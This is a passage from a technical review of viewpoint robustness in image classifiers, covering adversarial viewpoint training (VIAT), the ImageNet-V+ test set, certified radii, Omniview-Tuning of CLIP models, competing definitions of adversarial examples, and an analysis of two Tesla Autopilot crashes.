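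Some of this gain does not depend on unusual views. Training on renders of typical views alone, such as a hot dog seen from above, raised ViT-B/16's accuracy on adversarial views by 17 points, probably because the model learned to handle computer graphics. Random views added another 21 points, and views found by the search added 16 more. For ResNet-50 the search mattered most, adding 26 points over random views.

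For ViT-B/16, most of the improvement came from extra renders made without searching for failures, which fits the idea that the training data lacked such views. The search still helped both networks considerably. Learning a mixture instead of a single peak made a difference of only about one point in the table.

The main text does not make clear whether the group searched again for each retrained network's worst viewpoints. If they reused viewpoints found against the original network, the test could have missed new weak spots in the retrained one. Even by these figures, ResNet-50 was still wrong on about 40% of the adversarial views.

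### Results on photographs

The gains were much smaller outside the renderer. The group tested ResNet-50 on frames from Objectron, a collection of videos of everyday objects:

| Object | Standard training | VIAT |
|---|---|---|
| Shoe | 76.28% | 76.73% |
| Camera | 81.42% | 86.93% |
| Mug | 97.67% | 99.07% |
| Chair | 38.82% | 39.75% |
| Computer | 60.19% | 63.40% |

The average gain is 2.3 points. Accuracy rose from 35.92% to 37.39% on ObjectNet's photographs and from 64.68% to 66.04% on the CO3D videos. Adding renders from random views had almost no effect on either.

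One reason may be that people film objects by walking around them, so the video collections contain few of the views that VIAT helps with. The gain was larger on MIRO, a set of 120 objects seen from all around, where accuracy rose from 57.41% to 65.86%. But on ObjectNet, which deliberately includes chairs on their backs, the gain was only 1.5 points. Training on clean renders of synthetic objects apparently helps little with a real chair in a cluttered bedroom, where pose is only one of several difficulties.

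### ImageNet-V+

The group also used GMVFool to build ImageNet-V+, a test set of about 100,000 images of the 1,000 IM3D objects. Its viewpoints came from searches against ViT-B/16, whereas those in ImageNet-V came from searches against ResNet-50.

The group tested 40 classifiers with ordinary training. The best, a large transformer trained with MAE, scored 29.37%. ViT-B/16 scored 11.80%, below ResNet-50's 15.74%, although it had done much better than ResNet-50 when they searched against each network separately. The selection effect in ImageNet-V thus also appears here, with a different victim model.

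After VIAT, ViT-B/16 scored 75.49% and Swin-B 79.25% on ImageNet-V+. These scores are weak evidence of robustness on new objects, because VIAT trains on 90% of the IM3D objects and ImageNet-V+ uses all of them. Roughly nine in ten test images therefore show an object the networks had already seen from adversarial viewpoints. GMVFool also chose the views for both training and testing. The scores are more comparable to Alcorn and colleagues' 6.7% error on training objects than to their result on held-out ones.

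Even with familiar objects, ResNet-50 reached only 31.28% on ImageNet-V+ after VIAT, about half its score on the 100 held-out objects. Ruan and colleagues do not explain the difference. One possible reason is that the networks had to choose among all 1,000 ImageNet classes in this test. The other convolutional networks also improved by only 14 to 24 points, compared with 44 to 64 for the three transformers.

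*Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2023), an extended version of the VIAT paper, reports scores for vision-language models, which had no special training on viewpoints. The largest BLIP-2 model scored 57.92% on ImageNet-V+, nearly twice as much as the best of the 40 classifiers, but about 26 points below its score of 83.76% on ordinary views of the same objects.

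### A certified radius

Because a search can miss failures, the extended paper adds ViewRS, a method for proving that no failure exists within a certain distance of a viewpoint. It adapts randomised smoothing, which researchers developed for pixel changes.

The proof does not apply to the network itself but to a smoothed classifier built from it. To classify an object at viewpoint v, the smoothed classifier adds random shifts to v, renders the object from each shifted viewpoint and averages the network's answers. Moving v slightly changes the set of shifted viewpoints only slightly, so the average cannot change much. If the correct class has an average probability p above one half, the answer stays the same for every shift shorter than

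$$r = \tilde{\sigma}\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here σ̃ is the standard deviation of the random shifts, which the group set to 0.1, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal curve used earlier for noisy images. With p = 0.9 the radius is 0.128, and with p = 0.99 it is 0.233. The program estimates p from 1,000 renders and uses a cautious value so that an object's certificate is wrong at most one time in a thousand. Even if all 1,000 renders are correct, the cautious value of p is about 0.993, which limits the radius to about 0.25.

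| Network | Average radius before | Average radius after VIAT | Objects certified correct before | Objects certified correct after VIAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.105 | 0.150 | 41% | 77% |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.167 | 0.201 | 78% | 94% |
| Swin-B | 0.184 | 0.193 | 85% | 90% |

A radius of 0.1 allows a shift of up to 18° in the angle that covers the full circle, or up to 3° and 7° in the other two angles. But the radius limits the combined shift, so the full-circle angle can shift by 18° only if the other five numbers stay fixed. If all six change by equal shares, it can shift by only about 7°.

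The certificates also show stability only for small camera movements around one natural viewpoint per object. The views that fool a classifier may be far outside that range, so a network with an excellent certificate can still misclassify an overturned bus.

The smoothed classifier needs renders from many viewpoints around the current one, so it needs a radiance field of the object. A car's camera that captures a single frame of an unknown object has no such field, and the certificate does not cover the network's prediction for that frame. The certificate also covers only the rendered copy, so it may not hold for the real object if the copy is flawed.

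### Tuning CLIP-type models

Retraining ResNet-50 on 1,000 objects with VIAT took around 400 GPU hours. In *Omniview-Tuning*, Ruan and colleagues look for a method that needs less compute and suits models such as CLIP. They render all the training views in advance and select difficult ones instead of searching for new viewpoints.

Their dataset, MVCap, has 4.6 million images with captions, covering about 95,000 objects. Some are frames from videos of real objects. The rest are renders of 24,495 3D models, each from 100 random viewpoints in the upper hemisphere, so this part has no views from below. A vision-language model wrote the captions. It also misidentified objects seen from odd angles, so the group included the correct class in its instructions.

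Before each pass through the data, the program finds a weighted centre c for each object's embeddings (the image encoder's lists of numbers, one per picture) and picks the five views farthest from it. Training then minimises

$$L_{\text{text}} + \lambda \sum_{i} \sum_{j \in O_i} d(z_{ij}, c_i)$$

where L_text is CLIP's usual loss for matching images with captions, O_i is the set of five outlying views of object i, z_ij is the embedding of view j and d is the distance between embeddings. The full version also adds a margin to each distance. Pulling only the outliers towards the centre is meant to leave the rest of what the model has learned undisturbed. For the same reason, the group kept the original weights frozen and trained small additional modules, about 6.6 million parameters for a model with 151 million.

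The table shows accuracy before and after this training.

| Test | OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | MetaCLIP ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 66.5% → 67.8% | 75.2% → 77.3% | 79.1% → 77.7% |
| CIFAR-100, small photographs | 75.8% → 65.0% | 83.7% → 79.2% | 84.1% → 84.0% |
| ImageNet-R, drawings and other renditions | 61.0% → 50.3% | 74.5% → 71.3% | 81.8% → 77.0% |
| ImageNet-V+ | 37.1% → 59.5% | 53.2% → 69.8% | 66.4% → 75.4% |
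| OOD-CV, unusual poses | 46.9% → 52.8% | 52.4% → 57.3% | 58.9% → 57.0% |
| MIRO | 33.0% → 35.4% | 42.3% → 50.0% | 48.1% → 46.4% |

Ruan and colleagues conclude that the method greatly improves robustness to viewpoint without a significant loss elsewhere. Two overlaps between training and test data make the results look better than they are. MVCap includes the IM3D objects, which are the objects in ImageNet-V+, so the largest gains are on a test with familiar objects. The training data also included ImageNet's training photographs, so a stable score on ImageNet does not show that the method has no side effects.

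Results on the other tests were less favorable. The smaller OpenCLIP model lost about 11 points on both CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-R. The group reports an average loss of 2.6 points on five sets of unusual images, but that average combines an 8-point gain on one set with losses of 10.7 points on renditions and 7.8 points on sketches. The larger OpenCLIP model lost less and gained clearly on OOD-CV and MIRO, so the method looks worthwhile for that model. MetaCLIP, initially the strongest of the three, lost about two points on both of those tests, and its average over all 12 tests barely changed, from 66.6% to 66.5%.

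Choosing the most outlying views also made very little difference. With views picked at random instead, the smaller OpenCLIP model averaged 51.5% on the viewpoint tests, compared with 52.6% for the full method. VIAT's search gained 16 to 26 points over random views, but it could look for new viewpoints anywhere in the permitted range, while this method chooses from a fixed set of pictures. The term that pulls views of the same object together mattered more. Training the larger OpenCLIP model on the captioned pictures alone raised the same average from 53.4% to 56.0%, and the complete method reached 62.3%.

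The group then replaced the original CLIP encoder in LLaVA with a tuned one and checked whether the model's captions named the right object. On ImageNet-V+, the share of adequate captions from the smaller LLaVA model rose from 32.1% to 41.0%. On OOD-CV's photographs of unusual poses, it rose only from 58.7% to 59.1%. Two CLIP encoders trained to resist pixel changes did worse than the original on both sets, scoring about 23% on ImageNet-V+.

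### Viewpoint training since 2025

More recent work has mostly moved from naming objects to other tasks, which raise the same questions of whether special training is necessary and what its drawbacks are. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) tested image encoders, without further training, on marking out objects seen from new camera positions. DINO-family encoders, which learn from pictures without captions, did better than those trained on images and text together, but all got worse as the viewpoint changed. The paper concludes that a solution will probably require training objectives or designs that take 3D structure into account.

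*View Invariant Learning for Vision-Language Navigation in Continuous Environments* (2025) trained agents, which follow written directions through a building, to handle different camera heights and angles. The training substantially improved their results when the camera varied. Their success rate in unfamiliar buildings was also about two percentage points higher than that of GVNav, a method designed for a low camera, even though they had not trained on matching low-camera examples.

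*PROGRESSLM* (2026) tested how well vision-language models could judge a task's progress when the reference pictures came from a different camera. Most models did much worse than when the camera was the same. Asking them to reason first helped weak models little. It improved strong ones such as GPT-5 only modestly, and often lowered their accuracy on the same-camera questions. A model the researchers trained specifically on such judgements had consistently smaller gaps between the two conditions.

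## Adversarial examples or gaps in the training data?

Alcorn and colleagues present the failures as errors on out-of-distribution inputs, including natural ones that no adversary made, but a few sentences later they call the same poses adversarial. They define an adversarial example as an input that an adversary has crafted to make a model misbehave, which doesn't cover a pose drawn at random. This inconsistency arises partly because researchers have used the term in several ways since 2013.

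### Four definitions

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the term. They start with an image x that a network f classifies correctly and look for the smallest change r that makes the network return some other label l:

$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l, \quad x+r \in [0,1]^m$$

The last condition keeps all m values of the altered image between 0 and 1, so it is still a valid picture. The group could only approximate the solution, but this was enough to make AlexNet label randomly chosen photographs "ostrich". The average distortion was 0.0065, less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image.

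The same paper contrasts these failures with failures on new viewpoints. Researchers had hoped that deep networks could correctly label images far in pixel values from any training example, such as a familiar object seen from a new viewpoint. They had assumed that networks would at least handle images very close to a training example, but the paper showed that networks often misclassify those too. The term "adversarial example" originally covered these nearby failures, whereas a network that misreads a bus from an unfamiliar side fails at the harder task of labeling distant images.

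Goodfellow and colleagues kept the requirement that the change be small. An 8-bit image discards any detail finer than one brightness step, so they argue that a classifier should not respond to smaller changes. They also distinguish ordinary augmentation, which adds variations expected in use, such as shifted pictures, from adversarial training, which adds images that are unlikely to occur naturally but expose a flaw in the model. Buses sometimes tip over, so pictures of overturned buses would count as ordinary augmentation. The small-change definition is still in use, for example in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

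Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, dropped that requirement. They adopt a broader definition, also from Goodfellow, under which an adversarial example is any input that "an attacker has intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake". What matters is who supplied the input, so a claim about adversarial examples needs a threat model, which is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and is able to do. They sort attackers by what they may supply:

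| The attacker may supply | Example |
|---|---|
| A given image, changed so slightly that nobody can tell | They found no real system where an attacker needs this |
| A given image, changed in any way that keeps its content | A pirate crops a boxing broadcast to get it past a copyright filter |
| Any input that looks genuine to a person | A banned visitor walks past a face-recognition camera in disguise |
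| Any input with a certain content | Spam email |
| Anything at all | A thief tries to unlock a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

Most research on defences assumed an attacker much like the one in the top row, but the group could find no realistic case of such an attacker. Pose attacks belong in lower rows. Tipping over a particular stop sign changes a given scene but keeps its content, while an attacker free to pick any bus and any angle only has to make sure the picture shows a bus.

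*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) defines adversarial examples by human judgement instead of by comparison with a starting image. It proposes a contest in which a model sorts pictures into birds and bicycles and may abstain when unsure. An attacker can submit any picture, and wins if every human judge agrees on what it shows and the model confidently gives the other answer. To prevent constant abstention, the rules require models to correctly label at least 80% of a set of ordinary pictures. The contest was meant to test safety against accidents as well as attacks, so under this definition a misclassified image of an overturned bus counts as an adversarial example even if the bus overturned by accident. *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (2021) uses a similar definition, but its attackers make large, visible changes to an image.

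Ian Goodfellow co-authored all four founding papers, so the change in meaning seems to reflect growing doubt about whether tiny changes were the right thing to study, more than a disagreement between groups of researchers.

### Five tests and the cases

These definitions, together with the work on known training distributions, suggest five tests for any failure:

1. Did someone choose the input against the model? Gilmer and colleagues' definition requires this.
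2. Is the input a small change from one that the model gets right? This was the original meaning.
3. Does the input lie in the training distribution? Madan and colleagues regard failures inside it as a stricter and more worrying kind, because they need no malicious outsider to alter the image. For the same reason, they call their method a search instead of an attack.
4. Can a person still name the object? Brown and colleagues made this the condition for a valid attack.
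5. Would more data remove the failure? Goodfellow and colleagues' distinction between augmentation and adversarial training raises this question.

The table applies the tests to the main experiments.

| Case | Chosen against the model? | Small change? | In the training distribution? | Can a person name it? | Would more data help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel changes (Goodfellow and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Random noise barely, altered images yes |
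| Rotated and shifted photographs (Engstrom and colleagues) | Yes | To a person yes, in pixels no | Partly | Almost certainly | Probably |
| Rendered poses (Alcorn and colleagues) | Only in the targeted search | Mostly not | Probably not | Unknown, some views ambiguous | On the same objects yes, on new ones little |
| Photographs at assigned angles (Barbu and colleagues) | No | No | Mostly not | Yes, about 95% | Partly |
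| Objects turned about an axis (Abbas and Deny) | No | No | Mostly not | Usually | Apparently |
| Withheld vehicle views | No | No | No, by design | Presumably | Yes |
| Renders varied one factor at a time (Ibrahim and colleagues) | No | No | No, by design | Unknown | Partly, with a lot of variety |
| ViewFool (Dong and colleagues) | Yes | No | Mostly not | Meant to be so | On new renders yes, on photographs little |
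| AdvDreamer (Ruan and colleagues) | Yes | No | Unknown | Probably | Unknown |
| CMA-Search on renders (Madan and colleagues) | Yes | Yes, in camera position | Yes | Unknown for tiny or cropped objects | Unknown |
| Self-crossing curves (Kindermans and Staats) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Often ambiguous | Yes |
| Pictures shown to people and networks (Ollikka and colleagues) | About half of the rotated ones | No | Mostly not | Yes, 98.9% | Unknown |

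No pose experiment gives the same answers as the pixel changes. CMA-Search comes closest, and it differs on the training distribution.

### Why the rows disagree

The first column records how someone found a picture, which you can't tell from the picture itself. If a random draw and a search both produce the same image of an overturned bus, only the one from the search is adversarial in Gilmer and colleagues' sense. Selection does change the results, though. In the comparison with human observers, the poses that one network got wrong were also harder for other networks, but not for people.

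Search also matters much less for poses than for pixels. Szegedy and colleagues describe adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling rarely hits. On handwritten digits, changes of about 0.06 per pixel fooled two of their networks on every image, while larger random noise of 0.1 caused no errors in either network. By contrast, random viewpoints within ViewFool's limits fooled ResNet-50 more than half the time, so finding such failures doesn't require an optimiser. The evidence from CMA-Search is mixed. About a quarter of random renders fooled ResNet18 without a search, but the search also found errors within a degree or two of views that the network classified correctly.

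Whether a change is small depends on the measure. In the table, slightly rotating a photograph counts as a small change because a person hardly notices it, and slightly moving the camera counts as one because the camera's position barely changes. Either can still change the pixel values a lot.

Retraining on failures helped greatly in VIAT but not at all on the artificial data of Madan and colleagues. This is because ordinary photographs contain few odd viewpoints, while the artificial data already covered the whole range. Retraining on failures can therefore serve as a diagnosis, since a large gain on new objects suggests that the original training data had few or no examples of similar views.

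Improvement from training on adversarial examples does not by itself show that the training data had a gap. Goodfellow and colleagues cut errors on their altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9% by training on such digits, although better photography could not have supplied those images. Comparing with random samples helps tell the two explanations apart. If random samples fix most of the problem, it is mainly a gap in coverage. If only samples chosen to fool the model fix it, the small-change explanation fits better. Training on random noise of the same size left the digit error rate at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise. Random views helped much more with poses. In the VIAT experiments, they brought most of ViT-B/16's gain and about half of ResNet-50's, though part of that came from adding renders of any kind.

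### A gap in the training data

Some of the evidence for a data gap comes from the experiment with withheld vehicle views, where more varied training data improved the results even though the number of images stayed the same. Networks also do worst at angles that people seldom photograph, and several models trained on much larger collections do better without special treatment for pose.

One weakness of the training-data explanation is that nobody has counted the unusual views in the large image collections. Without a count, the explanation can fit almost any result, because any failure or success can be attributed to how many tilted objects were in the model's training data.

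Gaps in the training data may well be the main cause, but tests by Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that closing them would require nearly full variety in the training data for every class.

### A worst-case failure that survives full coverage

Madan and colleagues built a training set that came close to containing every object from every side, and their search still found errors from most starting points after tiny camera movements. This is the best evidence that missing views don't fully explain the failures. A company that filled every gap in its data might still have a classifier that fails on views very close to ones it classifies correctly.

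However, training data can cover a range without covering it densely. The training renders were sparse, and the classifiers were inaccurate even before any search. With far denser training data, a search lowered the accuracy of the classifier of self-crossing curves by only a few points, and networks trained on the artificial data could become robust in 20 or 100 dimensions. Nobody has yet shown that the failures persist when coverage of real or rendered objects is dense and accuracy is nearly perfect.

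Some failures will survive any realistic amount of data for a simpler reason, which is that the model will still make some errors. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker changes nothing and waits for an ordinary input that the model gets wrong. This works against any model with test errors. An attacker who can choose the pose can do much better by turning the object until the model errs.

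### A lack of 3D understanding

Alcorn and colleagues accept that training on many more 3D objects might help, but suspect that future models would benefit more from "better incorporation of 3D information". They think a model should learn the 3D shape of a bus and use it to infer how the bus looks from other angles, instead of learning each view from separate images. People seem to be able to do this, since they recognise a rotated object nearly every time if they have long enough to look.

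Ibrahim and colleagues provide the most direct support. If a network learned how rotation affects solid objects in general, seeing shoes and toys in many poses should help it recognise a tilted bus. In their experiment, it did not help. This would be expected if the network learns views separately for each class, but a shortcut that links unusual poses to the classes shown in many poses could also explain the result.

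The main problem with this view is that some models without any built-in 3D machinery do well, such as Gemini 1.5 Flash on rotated objects and MetaCLIP on ViewFool's images. Several newer models can recognise a rotated photograph but do badly at judging angles or predicting the result of a rotation. Naming an object from an unusual angle evidently requires less geometry than the hypothesis implies.

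"3D understanding" is also hard to tell apart from a large stock of stored views, because both give the right answer on familiar classes. A sharper test would train a network on many objects seen from all sides, then teach it a new object from one side only. Unusual poses would be spread evenly over the classes so that the network could not use pose to guess the class. A model that represents solid shapes should recognise the new object from other sides wherever the first view reveals enough of its form, while a model that depends on stored views should not.

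### Views that do not identify the object

Alcorn and colleagues call the task ill-posed, which suggests that some objects may not be identifiable from the picture. In those cases neither more data nor a better defence would help, and a classifier should respond with low confidence. Inception-v3's median confidence in its wrong answers was 0.21, so its low confidence may have been partly appropriate in some cases.

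Ambiguity cannot explain most of the failures, though. Inception-v3 labelled 3.09% of random poses correctly for the median object. If half of those poses were unidentifiable by people and the network got all of them wrong, its accuracy on the other half would still be only 6.2%. If nine in ten were unidentifiable, its accuracy on the rest would be 31%. In the comparison with networks, people identified nearly all of the rotated objects, though they chose between two labels and the researchers had picked objects with distinctive shapes. And labelling a school bus "punching bag" with a confidence of 1.0 is wrong even if the exact kind of vehicle is unclear.

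Brown and colleagues offer a practical way to remove the ambiguity. They chose birds and bicycles because the two are hard to confuse, and they keep only pictures on which all the judges agree. The same procedure could be applied to random renders to separate the views in which a classifier should be able to name the object from those where it should abstain. None of the pose searches did this, so their failure rates include both kinds of view.

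Alcorn and colleagues point out that a self-driving car cannot simply abstain when an unknown object is coming towards it, because it has to estimate at least some of the object's properties to avoid harm. For example, it has to detect that something large and solid is in its lane, even if it does not classify the object as a school bus.

### What the label changes

A developer who sees the failures as a gap in the training data will collect more pictures, and the retraining experiments suggest that these should cover several objects in every class. The developer does not need to search for the current model's worst viewpoint, although a search can make each training image more useful.

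A developer who expects an attacker has to consider who controls the object's pose. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of a stop sign, which other researchers had attacked with carefully designed alterations. Someone who wants to cause a crash can knock the sign over, put a bag over it or cover it with a picture of another sign, none of which takes any knowledge of machine learning. They add that wind also blows signs over. The camera image is the same whether a vandal or the wind knocked the sign down, so a car that handles missing signs safely is protected against both.

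It also matters whether the attacker or the defender moves first. If the attacker has to commit to a method before the defender builds the model, the defender can collect samples of the attack and train on them. If the attacker goes second and can query the finished model, the defender has to prepare for poses that nobody has found yet. ImageNet-V, the set of images from ViewFool, is fixed, so a network could learn to handle its viewpoints and still fail on those found by a new search. A good score on it is therefore weak evidence of safety against an attacker who can run such a search. But a pose attacker may not need queries. If random viewpoints fool a network 54% of the time, as they did ResNet-50, an attacker who picks viewpoints at random succeeds after about two tries on average.

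Defences can also cost accuracy on ordinary images, which makes it important to estimate how often the bad cases occur. VIAT lowered the vision transformer's accuracy on photographs by 0.32 points and raised it by 54 points on adversarial viewpoints. The training is then worth having if more than about 0.6% of the images in use are of the adversarial kind:

$$q \times 54.0 > (1-q) \times 0.32 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q > 0.006$$

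Here q is the share of adversarial views. The gains and losses both come from a single experiment, and the 54-point figure is for renders. If the gain on real objects were only 1.5 points, as it was for ResNet-50 on ObjectNet, the threshold for q would be about 18%. In a similar comparison that Gilmer and colleagues reproduce, a defence against pixel changes is worthwhile only if attackers are present at least 7.1% of the time.

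That paper is divided on whether to report an average or a worst case. Most of its writers hold that a classifier with more errors in the space an attacker can reach should be easier to attack. Goodfellow disagrees in a separate section, arguing that the number of possible errors is usually irrelevant. He thinks the frequency of errors under the conditions of use matters for ordinary use, while security depends on whether errors are easy to find, easy to repeat and shared between models.

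The best-known figure for poses, 97% for Inception-v3, does not meet Goodfellow's standard for either question because it gives equal weight to every orientation and involves no attacker. The transfer rates come closer to his standard for security because they measure whether different models share the errors, but several lack a proper baseline.

ViewFool's 98% figure comes from a worst-case search. A developer who reports it should also report the failure rate at random viewpoints, because neither number is enough on its own to judge the risk.

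### Two crashes

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, hit the side of a semitrailer near Williston, Florida, and its driver died. Alcorn and colleagues open their paper with this crash as an example of a vision system failing on a natural input. They write that the car failed to recognise a white truck against a bright sky, "an unusual view that might be OoD" (out-of-distribution).

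The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and gave a different account. The truck was turning left across the car's path. The car's emergency braking was built to recognise vehicles ahead in its own lane, and the board concluded that the system "was not designed to, and did not, identify the truck" crossing in front of it. The recorded data contain no sign that the car detected a vehicle or any other object just before the impact. A witness said that sun glare was not a problem.

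The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration found no defect. None of the manufacturers it asked had designed emergency braking for crossing traffic in cars up to the 2016 model year. In its track tests, neither the Tesla nor a Mercedes responded effectively to a vehicle crossing its path. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* gives the probable cause as the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention caused by overreliance on the automation.

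None of these findings concerns a misclassified pose. The trailer was upright and side-on, a very common view of a truck, so the five tests hardly apply. The system could also brake for an object that the camera had detected but could not classify as a vehicle, if the radar also detected it. A car of this kind could therefore misclassify a truck and still stop, or classify everything correctly and still crash because it was not designed to brake for crossing traffic. After a similar fatal crash in Delray Beach, Florida, in 2019, the NTSB faulted Tesla for failing to limit the system to the conditions it was designed for.

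The collision in Taiwan looks much more like the experiments. Early on 1 June 2020, a Tesla drove into a delivery truck that had overturned a few minutes earlier on National Highway 1. According to Taiwan English News' *Tesla on autopilot crashes into overturned truck*, the driver told the highway police that the car was on Autopilot at about 110 km/h and that he braked as soon as he saw the truck. Taiwan News' *Video shows Tesla on autopilot slam into truck on Taiwan highway* (2020) adds that he had expected the car to detect obstacles and slow down by itself.

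A Tesla owner who had watched the video suggested that the car could not detect the truck's odd shape. Other owners blamed the white paint or reflected sunlight. A car expert said that the automatic braking worked only for moving vehicles and would only warn the driver about a stationary one. If the expert was right, the car would also have hit the same truck parked on its wheels. The police were still investigating the cause, and the claim that Autopilot was on came from the driver.

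According to the reports, the truck's driver was standing in the road behind his vehicle to warn traffic, and he had to jump aside because the Tesla did not slow down for him either. This counts against the pose explanation, because standing is an ordinary pose for a person. The car's failure to react may have had nothing to do with the angle of the truck. Attributing the failure to the truck's pose would require the car's record of what its camera and radar detected on the approach, and ideally a repeat of the approach with the same truck upright.
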